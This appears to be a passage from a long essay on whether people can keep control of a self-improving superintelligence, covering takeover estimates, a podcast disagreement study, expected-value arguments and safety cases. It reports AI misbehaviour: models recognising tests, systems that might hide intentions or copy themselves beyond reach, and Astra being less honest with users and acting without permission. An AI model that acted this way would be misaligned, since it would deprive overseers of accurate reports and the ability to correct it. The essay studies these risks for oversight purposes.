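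But AI can't speed up everything that a correction requires. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always leave such challenges to later AI systems. Governments would still have to negotiate with one another, and people who relied on an AI for safety reviews would first need a reason to trust it. Some harms also spread faster than their remedies. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself, while vaccines have to be manufactured, distributed and given to each patient. People could therefore regain control of an AI and still be unable to undo the damage.

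A failure could become permanent. As people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise they need to find faults. A misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors, so going back one version would not remove the fault. More capable systems might also keep running on computers outside their developers' reach and form networks that are hard to contain.

In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) also argues that shutting such systems down would be harder than it sounds. He thinks they could have advantages over people in hacking, persuasion and politics, and eventually in robots and weapons. In his view, the Hugging Face attack developed in almost the same way as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and were not trying to take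 over completely. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This is a personal estimate, and the lectures' published summary includes no calculation to support it.

Much of the dispute is about whether people would notice a serious failure while they could still reverse it. If the system still runs only on its developer's machines, they can probably switch it off and return to an older version. That may no longer be possible if the system has copied itself elsewhere before anyone notices a failure. Slower progress makes it more likely that people will find the fault in time, but doesn't guarantee it, because a system could hide its intentions for years.

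Christiano concludes that people should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later, when it matters most. He doesn't want to leave this work until an emergency. In the accelerating case in the table, a government that began to prepare after the third doubling would have about ten weeks before the fifth.

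## Is this a real question or a philosophical one?

Christiano wants people to slow down before anyone knows whether a superintelligence would stay under control. Waiting for an answer first is reasonable only if people can expect one in time, which depends on what kind of question it is. If it were philosophical in the sense people mean when they dismiss a question, they could argue about it forever because no observation would favour either side.

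The question of whether humans can control a self-improving superintelligence is partly philosophical, but most of it isn't. It combines several questions that people would have to answer in different ways.

| Part of the question | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does a passenger control a car that ignores him for his own good? | Agreement on how to use the word |
| Mathematics | Can one procedure certify every possible safe program? | A proof |
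| Experiment | Does this system disable its off switch when it has the chance? | Tests on the system |
| Forecast | Will the systems of 2036 keep the goals of their predecessors? | Time, and until then theories and trends |
| Value | How big a risk of losing control is worth taking? | Moral argument, bargaining or a vote |

The definition and the value judgement are the philosophical parts. Once people agree on what counts as control, whether they have it over a particular system is a matter of fact, though nobody may be able to discover it in time. How many people were in Rome at noon on the first day of the year 100 is also a factual question, even though nobody will ever know the answer.

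People can easily answer one part of the question with a method that suits another. The undecidability proof is about all programs, so nobody can use it to forecast what a particular program will do. A test can show how a system behaved during the test, but not how much risk people should accept.

### What the two sides disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts people's actual arguments in a similar way. It draws on 491 episodes, from 2018 to March 2026, of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with AI researchers, executives and critics. Language models broke each guest's arguments about AI into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The models then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers. Of 9,182 pairs, 7,526 had incompatible conclusions.

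In each of these pairs the models looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

| Type of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two columns differ because people disagreed more often than average about causes and forecasts, and less often than average about values and current facts. Definitions account for the remaining 4% or so. Existential risk is a broader subject than control, but the pessimists' arguments were mostly about loss of control.

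The podcast's guests also discussed a contrasting case, AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said such programs can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements but questioned whether an artificial partner provides the good that people want from company, and more measurements of loneliness wouldn't settle that.

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree in a different way. LeCun concluded that people can manage the catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures, and Yampolskiy that controlling a superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The models found seven disagreements between them, with three at the root:

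- Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could well-behaved AI systems stop rogue ones, so that people could recover from a failure?
- People have usually found countermeasures to new technologies. Does that history apply to a risk that allows no second chance?

The other four disagreements follow from the one about gradual progress. One of the four is whether LeCun's analogy with the turbojet or Yampolskiy's with perpetual motion fits better.

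Koçak and colleagues call these three questions "researchable", which is truer of some than others. Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving. But LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree about every countermeasure in history and still disagree about whether those cases are evidence about superintelligence, which is the reference-class problem again. They also seem to hold control to different standards. Yampolskiy concludes, in part, that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and LeCun could accept that and still call the risks manageable. So part of their dispute is about what counts as control, and the study may underestimate how often people disagree about that.

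The study has other limits. Language models did almost all the work, and GPT-4.1 made the final decision whenever DeepSeek and Claude had both given an answer. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the later sorting of disagreements, which produced the percentages. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. One host chose all the guests, and the thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions. The method also classes disputes about whether evidence is good enough as disputes about values. That is awkward here, because the view that nobody can know in advance is a claim about whether evidence is good enough.

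Still, the main result is plausible. Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project in which opposing experts debated AI risk for months, which gave them ample time to reveal unstated values. That project also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal models.

### Evidence that could settle it

If people disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, evidence should eventually bring their views closer together. But some answers are much easier to support with evidence than others.

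A single superintelligence that stayed under control would refute the claim that control is impossible. No number of failures could prove that claim, because the next design might succeed. Establishing it would take a proof that no design can work.

Control has to last, and no finite record can show that it always will. A century of success would refute the claim that people must lose control within a century, but not Yampolskiy's claim, which is about permanent safety.

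Even a long record of control would be weak evidence against small risks. Suppose people controlled a superintelligence for 30 years. If its yearly risk of escaping were 10%, it would have only about a 4% chance of staying under control that long, so the record would be good evidence against a risk that high. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance would be 74%. As calculated earlier, a 99% chance of keeping control for a century requires a yearly risk of about 0.01%. To rule out a higher risk at the usual 95% confidence level, people would need about 30,000 years without a failure.

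A thousand similar systems running for 30 years could provide 30,000 years of experience. But they might share a flaw and all fail together, and a system that was waiting for a better opportunity would look safe throughout.

Failure could answer the question much faster. When a new drug harms its first patients, doctors stop giving it to others. But if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, they would learn that its design had failed too late to use the knowledge. Useful evidence has to come earlier and be less direct, such as whether goals drift less from one generation to the next, or whether people correctly predict a new model's failures from tests on the previous one. Each side could say in advance which results would change its mind.

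### Choosing without an answer

Developers and governments have to act before all this evidence is in. The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Let not building a superintelligence be worth 0, building one and keeping control +1, and building one and losing control −99. If *p* is the probability of keeping control, building is worth on average

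*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 99 = 100*p* − 99

This is above zero only if *p* is above 99%. In general, if losing control is *L* times as bad as success is good, building is better than not building only if *p* is above *L*/(*L* + 1).

| Losing control is this many times as bad as success is good | Building requires a probability of control above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

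The 99 is only an illustration, and choosing the real figure is a value judgement. But we can use the formula to check whether someone's opinions are consistent. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* notes that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. With a 75% chance of success, building beats not building only if failure is less than three times as bad as success is good. Few people would consider a permanent loss of control that mild, let alone extinction.

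Amodei could reply that the 25% isn't fixed. In a later essay, quoted and criticised in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that people can never reduce risks to precisely zero but can make them very small with the right choices. He could also reply that somebody else will build the system anyway. Suppose a company thinks it has a 75% chance of keeping control and a careless rival has 60%. If success counts as +1 and losing control as −99, building is worth −24 and leaving it to the rival is worth −39. The company does better by building if that would stop the rival and nothing else would. But both results are far below 0, which is what everyone gets if nobody builds, so companies have a strong reason to want an agreement that binds their rivals as well.

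### When all one has is a range

Suppose people can say only that the probability of control is between 10% and 99.9%. The average value of building is then between −89 and +0.9, and there is no single right answer about whether to build. Someone who settles on 55%, near the middle of the range, gets −44 and shouldn't build, while someone who settles on 99.5% gets +0.5 and should. Only about a hundredth of the range favours building, but treating every part of it as equally likely would rely on the principle of indifference again, with the same problems.

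A worst-case rule doesn't require a single probability. People compare the lowest value each option could have and choose the option whose lowest value is higher. Building could be worth as little as −89 and not building is worth 0, so they shouldn't build. The drawback is that only the bottom of the range counts. If the probability ranged from 98.9% to 99.99%, building would be worth between −0.1 and +0.99, and people following the rule would still refuse. The result also depends on the assumption that not building is worth 0. If not building had a terrible worst case, such as an epidemic that only a superintelligence could stop, the same rule might favour building.

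People can also wait and learn more. Suppose a design is equally likely to be sound, with a 99.9% chance of control, or flawed, with a 10% chance. Building it at once is worth about −44. Now suppose a year of research would reveal which it is, and the delay reduces the value by 0.1. People could then wait for the result and build the design only if it turns out to be sound. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.35, which is more than either building now or never building.

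But the research has to be very reliable. Suppose it clears every sound design but also clears 5% of flawed ones. Building a cleared design would then be worth about −3.4, so people would be better off never building. Clearing a design justifies building it only if the research catches about 99 in 100 flawed designs. Today's tests are unlikely to be that good if a model such as Astra can recognise them half the time.

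Extra time helps only if people use it to learn something or improve the design. During its August pause, OpenAI used smaller training runs to study its models' behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The employees who signed July's open letter asked for "the option to buy time". thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people can support having that option without believing it is time to slow down. Preparing to slow down requires much less sacrifice than slowing down, and it may be impossible to prepare in an emergency.

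### Who has to prove what?

Hunt and Yampolskiy appeal to the precautionary principle, which they describe as a call for positive proof of safety before anyone uses a new technology in the real world. They think the burden should be on companies to show that their products are safe, not on critics to show that the products are dangerous. The investor Marc Andreessen puts the burden on the critics. In the podcast argument that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he said that extraordinary claims require "extraordinary proof", and that claims of existential risk without testable hypotheses are religious speculation.

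Andreessen's standard doesn't clearly favour him. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary, but it is also quite extraordinary to claim that people will permanently control something far more intelligent than they are. Someone who thinks both claims lack good evidence doesn't have to believe either.

Nobody can suspend judgement about what to *do*, however, because a company either starts the training run or doesn't. Until the question is settled, what happens depends on who has the burden of proof, and societies assign that burden according to which mistake is worse. Prosecutors must prove guilt because people think it worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Drug companies must show that a medicine works and is acceptably safe before they sell it. Common Dreams gives a good reason to treat advanced AI more like medicine. When a chemical plant explodes,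 insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims, so the law can settle much of the liability afterwards. Nobody could compensate humanity for an existential catastrophe, so effective rules have to apply beforehand.

One serious objection to precaution is that its demand for proof, taken literally, is impossible to meet. Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that people can never have more than probabilistic confidence, so their version amounts to a ban. They would probably accept this, since they want a pause and write that there is "no hurry" to develop superintelligence. But someone can put the burden on companies and still ask for less than proof, such as good evidence that the probability of control is above 99%.

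Another objection is that delay can also kill people. If a superintelligence could cure cancer, millions of people would die of it each year that we went without one, and nobody has proved that going without one is safe either. The harm from delay depends on what people would give up. Rodriguez argues that people could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and keep using the present ones, which could still transform science and medicine.

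The benefits lost to a delay also have to be weighed against how much the delay improves the chance of control. If people are going to build the system eventually, raising the probability of control by one percentage point is worth (1 + *L*)/100, where success is worth 1 and *L* is how bad losing control is on the same scale. If losing control is 99 times as bad as success is good, that point is worth as much as success itself, so even a delay that gave up a large share of the benefits would be worthwhile. If losing control is only as bad as success is good, the point is worth 0.02, and a delay that gave up 5% of the benefits would have to raise the probability by 2.5 points. A company also stands to lose different things from a delay than society does. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it in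 contracts it can't cancel. A pause that is good for humanity could therefore be very bad for the company that has to decide on it.

People who fear a rival state also object that, for a country that believes the "dominance doctrine" described by Amadori and colleagues, holding back alone could mean permanent defeat by whoever builds a superintelligence first. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that other countries can check.

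Precaution can also prevent people from getting the evidence they are waiting for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for long tasks and let some of its staff use. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design better tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Researchers might not have found these faults if they had left the model switched off. But this way of learning is safe only while people can still pause access.

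### Safety cases

Companies in aviation and nuclear power have long had to argue that their systems are safe when nobody can prove it. They do this by writing a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or use.

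The bill-paying system from an earlier section shows how this works. Its developers might claim that it can't lose the company more than £50,000 before someone stops it. They could support this by saying that the system can access only one account, that the bank blocks payments above a total of £5,000 a day, and that staff check the account every week. It could then lose at most £35,000 between checks. An auditor can inspect the permissions, try to exceed the limit and see whether staff really do the checks. A critic can ask whether the system might persuade someone to raise the limit. The developers, auditor and critic can settle most of this without agreeing on whether humans can control AI in general.

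AISI, the British government's institute for AI safety research, wrote that existing models lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of human control, so testing their abilities was enough to show they were safe in this respect. As models become more capable, developers will have to make the harder argument that a system which could cause great harm won't do so, or that their safeguards would stop it.

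On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer rewards success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

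OpenAI's guidelines turn several problems in this dispute into things people can check. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers, including the head of safety, should each be able to veto a run. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to produce training data, which could help them stop a fault from passing to its successors. But the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not how a model is used inside or outside the company.

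By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that the new requirements were slowing its releases. Later that month, Altman and Brockman proposed safeguards at each capability threshold, which would extend the idea to the whole industry. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The first threshold would focus on whether people can reliably monitor the model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

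This would give people something definite to check, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code. Pachocki also concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. That preference doesn't specify how large a chance of losing control they would accept, which a threshold has to do.

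### Systems that don't exist yet

A safety case for a future superintelligence would have to rely on evidence from weaker systems, so it would need a premise that the results carry over. Whether they do is one of the main things people disagree about. Writing the premise down helps critics find it but doesn't make it better supported.

A safety case can also leave out a danger that nobody has thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi worries about relying on lists of dangers for this reason. He thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if fully carried out, but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

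The possibility of such mistakes limits how much confidence any safety case can give. Suppose the chance of control is 99.9% if the argument is sound, but only 50% if it contains a serious error, and there is a 5% chance of such an error. The overall chance of control is then about 97.4%, below the 99% in the example above. To get above 99%, people would have to be more than 98% sure that the argument was sound, which is hard to justify for a kind of machine that nobody has built.

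Self-improvement adds a difficulty because a safety case applies to a particular system in a particular use. If the system redesigns itself every week, last week's case may no longer apply. Developers would need a new case for each version, or one that covers every change the system could make to itself.

Safety testing can still produce a clear "no" for an existing system. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, developers could at least write down what its safety case would have to show and which results would make them stop. They would have to collect much of the evidence while building the system.
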